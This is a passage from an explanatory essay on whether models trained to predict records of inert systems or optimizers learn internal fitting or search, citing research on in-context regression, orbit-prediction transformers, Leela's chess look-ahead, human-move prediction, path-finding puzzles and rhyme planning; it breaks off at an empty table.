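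$$\eta\sum_{i} s_{i+1}\,(s_i\cdot s_t) \;=\; \Big(\eta\sum_{i} s_{i+1}s_i^{\top}\Big)\,s_t .$$

The left side is the weighted sum that attention computes, with step size η. The bracket on the right is the value of Φ after one gradient step from zero. The layer computes the prediction without storing Φ.

The correct answer is 0.125, so one step isn't enough. More steps would help, but it's quicker for earlier layers to rescale the current item first. The squares of the first numbers in the pairs add up to 5.25, and the best-fitting Φ is 2.625/5.25, or 0.5. If earlier layers divide the current item by 5.25, a single step of size 1 gives exactly 0.125. In several dimensions, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix, which a stack of attention layers can approximate a bit better with each layer. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that this works for *linear* attention, which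 leaves out a step that ordinary attention uses to turn comparisons into weights.

A proof that a network could run an algorithm doesn't show that training will find it, but a single layer of linear attention clearly did learn the algorithm in training. Its trained parameters and its loss matched those of the construction almost exactly. In linear models with more layers, the trained parameters were also very regular, and replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers made almost no change to the results.

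The evidence for ordinary transformers is less direct. The researchers used *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. The probes read off the coming item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, and the same was true of the current item after "division". As the context grew longer, the prediction errors of transformers with three and seven layers also fell in almost the same way as the errors of three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers. But any good method of minimizing squared error will make similar predictions, so similar error curves can't show which method the transformers use.

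The trained models could also apply their fitting procedure to a task that was not in their training. Given a list of unrelated inputs, each followed by an output that depended on it linearly, they predicted later outputs better as the list grew. Their error rose briefly before it fell, apparently because the early layers paired every item with the next one, including each output with the unrelated input that followed it.

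Von Oswald and colleagues call this procedure a mesa-optimizer. It fits Φ to minimize the squared error on numbers already in the context. That objective doesn't favor one future motion of the point over another, and the fitted Φ is of no use once the sequence ends. The procedure also doesn't compare actions or plans, so it isn't internal search and doesn't give the model a goal of its own.

### Newton's method, or just counting

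Later researchers mostly dispute which algorithm the networks learn. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on input-output pairs from randomly chosen linear rules. They argue that the transformers improve their fit much too quickly to be using plain gradient descent, and they found a closer match to iterative Newton's method.

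In the example above, this method finds 1/5.25 without dividing. It starts with a guess *m* and repeatedly replaces it with 2*m* − 5.25*m*². Starting from 0.1, the guesses are 0.148, 0.181 and 0.190, and multiplying each by 2.625 gives an estimate of Φ.

| Newton iterations | Estimate of Φ | Gradient steps needed for the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.263 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 4 |
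| 3 | 0.499 | 8 |

Each iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match the estimate. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer of their transformers improved the estimate about as much as three iterations, and that some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient steps. The transformers also performed well on data that varied much more in some directions than in others, a condition that greatly slows gradient descent.

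The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction for several layers also approximates the inverse, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work on a variant of gradient descent that does so and matches the speed of Newton's method. Either way, the network is minimizing squared error over the numbers in its context. Which method it uses doesn't matter much to the question of whether inert data can produce internal fitting.

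Other networks forecast inert systems without anything that looks like step-by-step optimization. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained two-layer transformers on one coordinate of a single simulated system, then had them forecast a different system. The forecasts beat simple baselines. The transformers behaved as if they treated the last few readings as one state and estimated how often each state had led to each other state earlier in the context. They combined more readings when the new system had more dimensions, although the sequence didn't directly include the number of dimensions.

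Estimating frequencies means fitting a table of probabilities to the context, so it still counts as internal fitting. But counting gives the best-fitting table directly, much as a fixed weighted sum of three temperature readings gives the best-fitting line's forecast.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found that a transformer can learn different mechanisms from the same type of source. The sources were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the training data came from a few chains, a two-layer transformer learned to recognize which chain it was reading and look up that chain's probabilities in its parameters. With many chains, it learned to count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. For numbers in between, it first learned to count, then switched to looking up memorized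 chains after more training. The number of chains and the length of training determined the mechanism, although all the chains were equally simple and none of them optimized anything.

### Good orbits, bad gravity

Planetary motion allows a sharper test of whether a predictor copies the mechanism behind its data, because there are two well-known ways to predict a planet's path. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

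In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, for a total of about 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the model predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a forecast that the planets wouldn't move, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times lower.

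To find out whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues designed an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. In Newton's account, everything about a planet's future follows from its *state*: the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. The probe works as follows:

1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state. Here the answers were simple linear functions of it.
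2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples, then record its answers for other orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks.
4. Check whether orbits with similar states tend to get similar answers, compared with an "oracle", a simple predictor that has the true state as its input.

A model that represents orbits by their state should do about as well as the oracle. The tested model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

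Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the outputs. The true law is

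$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

For one sample of systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, all equally strange. When the oracle made the predictions, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

The five formulas probably don't describe five laws inside the model. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, and if the predictions are bad enough, that formula may reflect almost nothing except their errors. The result is good evidence that the model couldn't easily use what it knew about orbits to predict forces, but weaker evidence about what it did instead.

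Another objection to the test is that the force depends on a planet's mass, but a model that learns only from positions can't infer that mass, because it has practically no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues' other tests largely answer this objection. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that the masses no longer mattered. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The resulting formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is simpler but still wrong.

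Predicting the orbits required little knowledge of forces. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed the same ellipse forever. A model that could work out the ellipse and the planet's speed along it would need nothing else.

### Ellipses from a long window, forces from a short one

Ziming Liu's blog post about his later work on the same problem, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this to predicting the path of a ball. Almost anyone can do that, probably by extending a familiar curve rather than solving Newton's equations. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tests how changing three features of a transformer's design affects what it learns about orbits.

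A transformer starts training with a random list of numbers for each bin, so two neighboring bins are no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system, and the model has to learn which are close together. To test how well the trained model released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this, Liu and colleagues first tried to read each bin's coordinate off its list of numbers. The best linear formula had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit drawn with these coordinates came out as a fuzzy cloud. In a simpler test with sine waves, the error in the coordinates recovered this way rose with the number of bins and fell with the amount of data. Doubling the bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

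Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids that problem but lets errors build up. When the model generates a long orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors add up until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, models using continuous coordinates predicted better than models using bins at every amount of training data tested. Without noise, the continuous models could do worse than the binned ones, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

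These models still represented ellipses better than forces. Liu and colleagues then made the third change, shortening the window of past positions that the model could use from 100 to 2. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation:

| Quantity read off by the probe | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
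| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

It makes sense that a short window leads to forces. If *r* is the planet's position, measured from the sun, and Δ*t* is the time between readings, then Newton's law gives approximately

$$r_{t+1} = 2r_t - r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{r_t}{|r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2 .$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path toward the sun. Suppose the planet is moving in a circle and is now at (1, 0), having been at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. With *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, the values Liu and colleagues used, the straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls the planet back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches its true position to three decimal places.

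With a longer window, the model can use the shape of the whole orbit. If the sun is at the origin and |*r*| is the planet's distance from it, every point (*x*, *y*) on the ellipse satisfies

$$|r| = \ell - e_x x - e_y y,$$

where the three constants ℓ, *e*ₓ and *e*ᵧ fix the ellipse's size, shape and direction. The equation is linear in the constants, so a predictor could find them by the same kind of least-squares fit that von Oswald and colleagues studied. The probes can't tell whether the transformer did it this way, but it had to get the constants from the context somehow, because they differ from orbit to orbit. The force rule contains no such constants, since *GM* was the same for every orbit in the data. A model with a short window could therefore learn one fixed formula and never fit anything to its context.

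So the same inert source could lead to internal fitting or to a learned shortcut, depending on how much of the past the model could use. The long window also gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects the ellipse less because it draws on many positions, while the force rule uses only two. Training that lowers the loss may therefore steer a model away from the mechanism that generated the data.

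The probes can show that a quantity is easy to read off without showing that the model uses it to predict, and they can find only quantities that someone thought to look for. Gravitational force is a fairly simple function of position, so a network might represent it partly by accident. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler simulation than Vafa and colleagues did, with a single planet and one length of time step. The contrast between the two windows is more informative than any single R² value, because the simulation and the probes were the same for both.

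Work on other architectures also suggests that design matters. The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) cites a network built to represent bodies and the pairwise forces between them, from which researchers could recover Newton's law. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a different kind of predictor trained on simulated orbits developed internal frequencies that scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's law relating a planet's period to the size of its orbit.

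### From small models to language models

All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's language models and a single kind of training data. One small model is enough to show that training on records of inert systems can produce internal fitting, but these experiments don't measure how strongly a weather table encourages fitting in a large language model when it makes up a tiny part of the training text.

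Von Oswald and colleagues note that their data, continuous numbers without the layered structure of text, are far from language. But they point out that the first half of their mechanism, which puts each item next to its successor, is also the first half of an *induction head*, a mechanism that earlier researchers found in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. During training, language models get better at learning from their context at about the time induction heads appear. However, an induction head's second half looks up a match rather than fitting a rule as von Oswald and colleagues' mechanism does, so finding the shared first half in a language model doesn't show that the model fits a rule.

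Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the gradient-descent account more directly in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* and found less support for it. They studied LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. To match von Oswald and colleagues' earlier construction, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in some of the model's parameter matrices would have to be zero, but far fewer were close to zero. They also gave the model eight labeled news stories in ten different orders. Its predictions depended considerably on the order, whereas gradient descent on all eight at once gives the same result in any order. Fine-tuning the model on the examples also had a different effect on its predictions than putting the examples in its context.

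This counts against the idea that language models run ordinary gradient descent on their own parameters, or on a natural subset of them, while they read. It doesn't rule out rougher kinds of fitting, such as estimating a trend from a column of numbers. Shen and colleagues leave the question open. *MesaNet* (2025) describes language models of up to a billion parameters with layers that solve a least-squares problem as they read, but the designers built in the solver, and training determines only what it fits.

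The orbit experiments probably apply to language models in one respect, because language models also receive numbers as tokens and have to learn which ones are close together. Language models are trained on far more numbers than Vafa and colleagues' model was, but a harbor's temperature record may still be harder to fit as text than as a list of measurements.

Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's full path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, even though all three models had surely read Newton's law many times. Current models are much stronger and might well recognize the pattern. Even so, the 2025 result suggests that a model can have read the correct law and still fail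 to apply it to a table of numbers.

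## Whether models trained to predict skilled play look ahead

Unlike planetary orbits, chess games are made up of moves that players choose. If predicting an optimizer ever pushes a model toward internal search, predicting chess moves should.

### What Leela's network learns to predict

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses both to explore possible continuations. In each round, it starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

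$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

until it reaches a position it hasn't visited, which the network then evaluates. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N*(total) is that number added up over all the moves in the position, and *Q* is the average evaluation of what came after it. The constant *c* controls how much the search relies on *P*. The search tries likely-looking moves first and gradually gives more of its visits to moves that turn out well.

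In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela's network that assigns probabilities to moves, with the search turned off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela's developers had trained it to predict the results of searches by an earlier Leela model. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of target for newer Leela networks. For example, if the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on a knight move, the target probability for that move is 75 percent.

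Leela's training target is a much cleaner record of optimization than a published chess game. It shows how promising the other moves looked, not just the move chosen, and it comes from a search, which is more consistent than a person. Leela is therefore a good test of what predicting a strong optimizer *can* produce, but it probably exaggerates how strongly the chess games in ordinary text push a model toward optimizing internally.

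The network plays well without the search. A slightly smaller version reached a Lichess rating above 2600 this way, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

### Finding the rook move before the knight move

Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50 percent and a far smaller network gave each at most 10 percent. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent.

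In one position, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes it, White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should have computed something about h4 before it chooses g6.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the winning move.
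2. Run it on a slightly altered board, with one piece moved or one pawn added or removed, where that move no longer works. They picked alterations that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the small network's.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the internal activity for one square, at one layer, with the activity from the altered board.
4. Check how far the probability of the winning move falls.

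A large fall means the network needed the information it held at that square. The rook move to h4 is the third move, counting the opponent's reply as the second. Replacing the activity at the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most important square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

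They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, and zeroing only the one that connects these two squares in that component lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components have attention patterns that match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these from passing on what the piece could do from its third-move square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

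A simple probe of the network predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

The 92 percent partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since Leela solves all of them and each has one clear line of play. In 83 percent of them, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The network might also have learned "sacrifice the knight, then mate with the rook" as a single pattern, which would let it hold information at h4 without working out the moves. The experiment on piece movements counts somewhat against this, because it suggests the network uses the consequences of having a rook on h4.

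Even so, search in the sense used here requires comparing options, so following one line of play doesn't count. Jenner and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

### Seven moves, and two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network on longer puzzles and on puzzles with two good answers. In seven-move puzzles, where the player makes four of the moves, a probe identified the seventh move's destination more often than a probe on a random network did. But its accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

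How much the later moves matter depends heavily on the type of position. In five-move puzzles, the fifth move's destination mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move and the player then moved somewhere else. It hardly mattered when the fifth move recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The component in layer 12 was most important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another component in that layer mattered more in puzzles that didn't. A general search procedure would presumably treat these cases more alike.

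Evidence on whether Leela compares options comes from 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two first moves. When Cruz disrupted the destination square of the third move in one line, the probability of the other line's first move often rose. So the network had represented a follow-up to each first move, and its choice between the first moves depended on those follow-ups.

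This is close to internal search, but a simpler reading is that each follow-up only supports its own first move. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. The result therefore doesn't show that the network evaluates where each line ends and picks the better one, as a search would.

The evidence for look-ahead is also weak on the opponent's replies. A search through a game depends on what the opponent can do, but when a reply went to a different square from the other moves, disrupting that square had little direct effect. Probes could still find some information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, which is plausible because they selected puzzles with obvious replies. Cruz accepts that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated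 pattern matching.

### Predicting what people play

Most chess games in ordinary text were played by people, who look ahead a little and often miss things. Researchers can test whether search helps predict human moves by adding it to a model trained on human games.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks with a design like Leela's but without the search. Each network learned to predict human moves from 12 million Lichess games between players of similar rating. At their best, the networks reported in detail predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves. Stockfish, an engine that searches for the best move, chose the same move as the human only 33 to 41 percent of the time, and the strongest version of Leela tested reached 46 percent.

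Knowing the best move helps to predict people's moves, including those of weak players. Among versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths, the strongest were best at predicting the moves of players at almost every rating, even though they played far better than those players. But learning people's habits helps much more. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten rounds of tree search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more rounds made no further difference.

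Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* by raising *c* in the formula above, which keeps the search closer to human play. Suppose Maia gives 70 percent to a natural move and 30 percent to a less natural one, and the search values them at 0.50 and 0.56. After 50 rounds with *c* = 2, the less natural move has about 17 visits, so the search still predicts the natural one. With *c* = 0.5, the less natural move has about 26 visits, so the search predicts it instead, even though it is only slightly better and people play it much less often.

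The results, in percent of moves predicted correctly, were:

| Players' rating | Maia alone | With search, best *c* | With search, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

The best setting improved predictions at every level, by 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 for the strongest. In Go, the gain for professional games was 0.7 points. Jacob and colleagues found that log loss also improved after they adjusted the search's output. They suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so modeling their planning helps more.

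Adding search to Maia shows only what search contributes beyond what the network already computes. A small gain could mean that Maia already learned to search internally, or that the players it predicts hardly calculate. For weak players, the second explanation seems more likely. Relying too much on the added search made predictions 3.7 points worse at a rating of 1100 but only 0.8 points worse at 1900, as you would expect if weak players' moves depend less on calculation.

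Later models also gained little from search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. Monroe and colleagues then reached 57.1 percent on the same test positions with Maia-3, which doesn't search and has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. A better network design and different training data therefore improved accuracy more than Allie's search did. On that test GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7 percent, ahead of the original Maia's 51.6, but it received the preceding moves while Maia received only the current position.

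### Experts and clocks

Adding search improves predictions much more for the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and trains a small network to adjust the probabilities. In fast Lichess games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent and lowered log loss by 18.5 percent. To account for the effect of extra training on elite games, Carlson also trained versions on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations, and attributes the gain to the evaluations.

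Over a mixture of fast and slower games, log loss improved by about 4 percent for ratings of 2800 to 2900, 12 percent for 2900 to 3000, and 22 percent above 3000. Below 2800 it improved by about half a percent, but most of those positions had no engine evaluations, so this figure doesn't test search. Most of the raw data above 3000 came from accounts that were openly computer programs or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but if any undetected engine users remain, an engine would predict their play well.

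The improvement was largest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely loses to a tactic and the player avoided it. This is what you would expect if elite players had calculated and Maia-3 had not. It suggests that training on human games gave Maia-3 little ability to calculate, or at least little ability to do so in these positions. Games between elite players were a small part of its training data, so the average pressure to learn to search in order to predict them may have been low.

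For predicting most players' moves, other information helps more than a search. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also receives the players' remaining time. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 when the player was nearly out of time. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. The two models also differ in training data, and part of Maia-3's deficit arises because it never trained on positions with so little time left. Still, a person with three seconds left isn't searching much, so searching would do little to help a model predict their move.

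Nobody knows how much of the remaining error a better model could remove. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model would score far below 100 percent.

### A predictor of blunders that can find good moves

*Maia-2* trained a single network to predict players of all ratings, with the rating as an input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined whether this network computes only weak play when the rating is low. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one.

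Jiao and colleagues then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating given to the network as input. They also retrained only the network's final layer to output the best move, using a separate copy of the layer for each concept. With input ratings below 1200, the network found the best move in 14.4 percent of the test positions before this retraining and 82.8 percent after it.

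The concepts describe the current board, so this isn't evidence of search. It is relevant to the claim that a model could reuse its predictive machinery to optimize, because retraining about 8 percent of the parameters turned a network that predicted blunders into one that usually picks the best move. The researchers included only positions that the network could already solve when the input rating was high, which made this result easier to get. Someone also had to supply the new objective, since predicting weak players' moves would not have led the network to output better ones.

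### A path that training fails to find

Even when search would clearly lower the loss, ordinary training may not produce it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a very simple puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. For example, it might receive these connections in random order:

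> 20→14, 7→3, 3→12, 7→5, 12→8, 5→20. Start: 7. Goal: 14.

The answer is 7, 5, 20, 14, which is easy to find by working backward from 14. The only connection into 14 comes from 20, and the only connection into 20 comes from 5, so the first step from 7 must be to 5.

Models trained in the usual way don't learn this, because training offers them an easier way to predict most of the answer:

1. To predict each number, the model sees the correct answer up to that point. When it has to predict 20, it can already see "7, 5".
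2. Only one connection leads out of 5, so the model can find "5→20" in the list and copy the 20. It can get 14 in the same way, without using the goal.
3. The model learns this copying rule quickly. Its loss on those numbers falls almost to zero, and they stop teaching it anything.
4. Only the first step is left. Two connections lead out of 7, so copying doesn't help, and the model has to trace the path back from the goal.
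5. Tracing only part of the way back is no better than guessing. If each of four backward steps could use any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only the correct one would lower the loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. On new puzzles, the trained models picked the first step at random and then followed that path, so they were right about half the time with two paths and about a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

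Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 training puzzles and saw the same failure in small transformers, a larger pretrained transformer and Mamba, a different architecture, so the failure wasn't due to a shortage of examples or to one type of network. All the models eventually fitted the training puzzles perfectly, so they must have memorized the first steps. With two paths, guessing leaves one bit of avoidable loss per puzzle, all of it on the first step, and training never removed it.

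Changing what the model had to predict helped. When the answers ran backward, from the goal to the start, each step needed only one lookup, and even small models learned the task. Hiding the correct answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. The model then had to predict every number from the puzzle alone.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found another remedy, which is to train the model to predict the next two numbers at once. With two paths of five points each, this brought accuracy to 100 percent, while ordinary training stayed at 50 percent. The model still wrote one number at a time when tested. They explain the result with a smaller puzzle, in which the goal comes two numbers after the start. Predicting that second number trains the first layer to look up the goal in the question, and the second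 layer can then find the point that leads to it.

Ordinary training made some progress once the copying rule was removed. Huang and colleagues also used puzzles in which the path branches at every point, so the model can never just follow it. Ordinary training then improved with more data and larger models, though predicting several numbers at once still worked better in most settings. The advantage varied by task. Accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent in Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and from 10 to 87 percent in 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle.

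*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* trains a two-layer model on written-out searches that include dead ends, so the model doesn't have to find the whole path before writing the first step. One attention head learns to favor neighbors that the search hasn't visited, and another learns to give a lower score to going back. As a result, the model moves forward whenever it can and otherwise retraces its steps.

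Records of real optimizers vary in how closely they resemble the original puzzle. The delivery log lists six stops and then the order in which the van visited them. Once a model has seen the first few stops in that order, it can often guess the rest by picking the nearest remaining stop each time, so most of the planning goes into the first choice. In a chess game, every move is a new decision, as in the branching puzzles. Training on chess games should therefore do more to teach a model to search than training on many records of finished plans, even if good planning produced both.

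### Planning a rhyme

Researchers have also found signs that language models plan their own sentences. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude wrote any of the second line, internal features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Claude normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead.

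Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A model counts as planning a later word if it has an internal feature for that word early on, and if suppressing the feature at that point changes both the next word and at least one of the words in between, and stops the later word from appearing. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, the model counts as improvising.

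By this test, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised. It completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. It planned when it had to sort a list of pairs by their second elements, which requires a "1" near the end of the code. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads up to it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

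The version of Gemma without instruction training also planned, though less effectively. This suggests that learning to predict text can produce some planning without any later rewards.

But planning a rhyme is easier than finding another agent's best move. If Claude settles on "habit" instead of "rabbit", it can write a line that leads there, and the couplet still works. A model that predicts a chess player has to find the specific move the player chose, which may depend on what the opponent could do in reply.

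During training on stored text, the model doesn't write the line at all. It predicts the words of a poet who probably had a rhyme in mind, and the rhyme is a hidden cause of the words before it. If *r* stands for the possible rhymes, then

$$P(\text{next word}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{next word}\mid r).$$

Suppose "starving" comes next in 20 percent of lines meant to end in "rabbit" and in none meant to end in "habit". A model that assigns the two rhymes equal probability gives "starving" 10 percent. If it can infer that the poet plans to use "rabbit", it gives 20 percent, and its loss is one bit lower whenever the word is "starving". So log loss rewards considering the rhyme early. Doing so takes the same kind of inference as estimating a trend from noisy temperatures. The model averages its predictions over the possible rhymes, weighted by how likely each one is, and doesn't have to look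 for the best one.

When the model later writes its own poem, the same inference works as a plan, because the model's prediction of how the line will end helps determine how it ends. But the model may not be picking early words for their effects. It may write "starving" only because a poet planning to end the line with "rabbit" would. A model with its own goal might choose an early word that no poet would use there, because that word made the rest of the line easier to predict. The rhyme and programming experiments don't distinguish between these cases, since suppressing a feature would change the later words in both.

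## Experiments that change the source of the record

The orbit experiments and the chess experiments used different models, kinds of data and tests, so comparing them can't show how the source of a record affects a predictor. A better test would keep the subject the same and change only the process that produced the data. A few researchers have done something close to this with taxi routes, board games, mazes and simple learning tasks.

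### Three ways to cross Manhattan

A year before the orbit study, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route names its starting point and its destination, then lists the direction taken at every intersection, such as "N" or "SW". The researchers produced the routes in three ways:

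- **Shortest paths.** For each of about 3 million real taxi rides, a program found the shortest route from pickup to dropoff.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** The program added random traffic delays to the streets before looking for the shortest route, and repeated this with 50 different sets of delays.
- **Random walks.** The taxi started anywhere and took between 3 and 100 random legal turns. Wherever it stopped became its "destination".

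The program that finds shortest paths is an optimizing process. The random walk is inert, because nothing picks a turn for where it leads.

On the usual tests, all three models' top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination. But predicting legal moves can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A model that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

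They therefore designed two metrics that use longer continuations. *Compression* compares two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model with a consistent map should accept the same ones. The model generates 30 continuations after one route, and the pair passes only if the model also gives every step in them a probability above 1 percent after the other route.

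*Distinction* uses routes that have led to different situations. Suppose "north, north, east" is legal from one corner, but from another corner there is no street east at the end. A model that accepts it from both corners has missed a difference. Recall is the share of real differences that the model picks up, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The results, in percent, were:

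| Source of the routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The researchers also tested detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid:

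| Source of the routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
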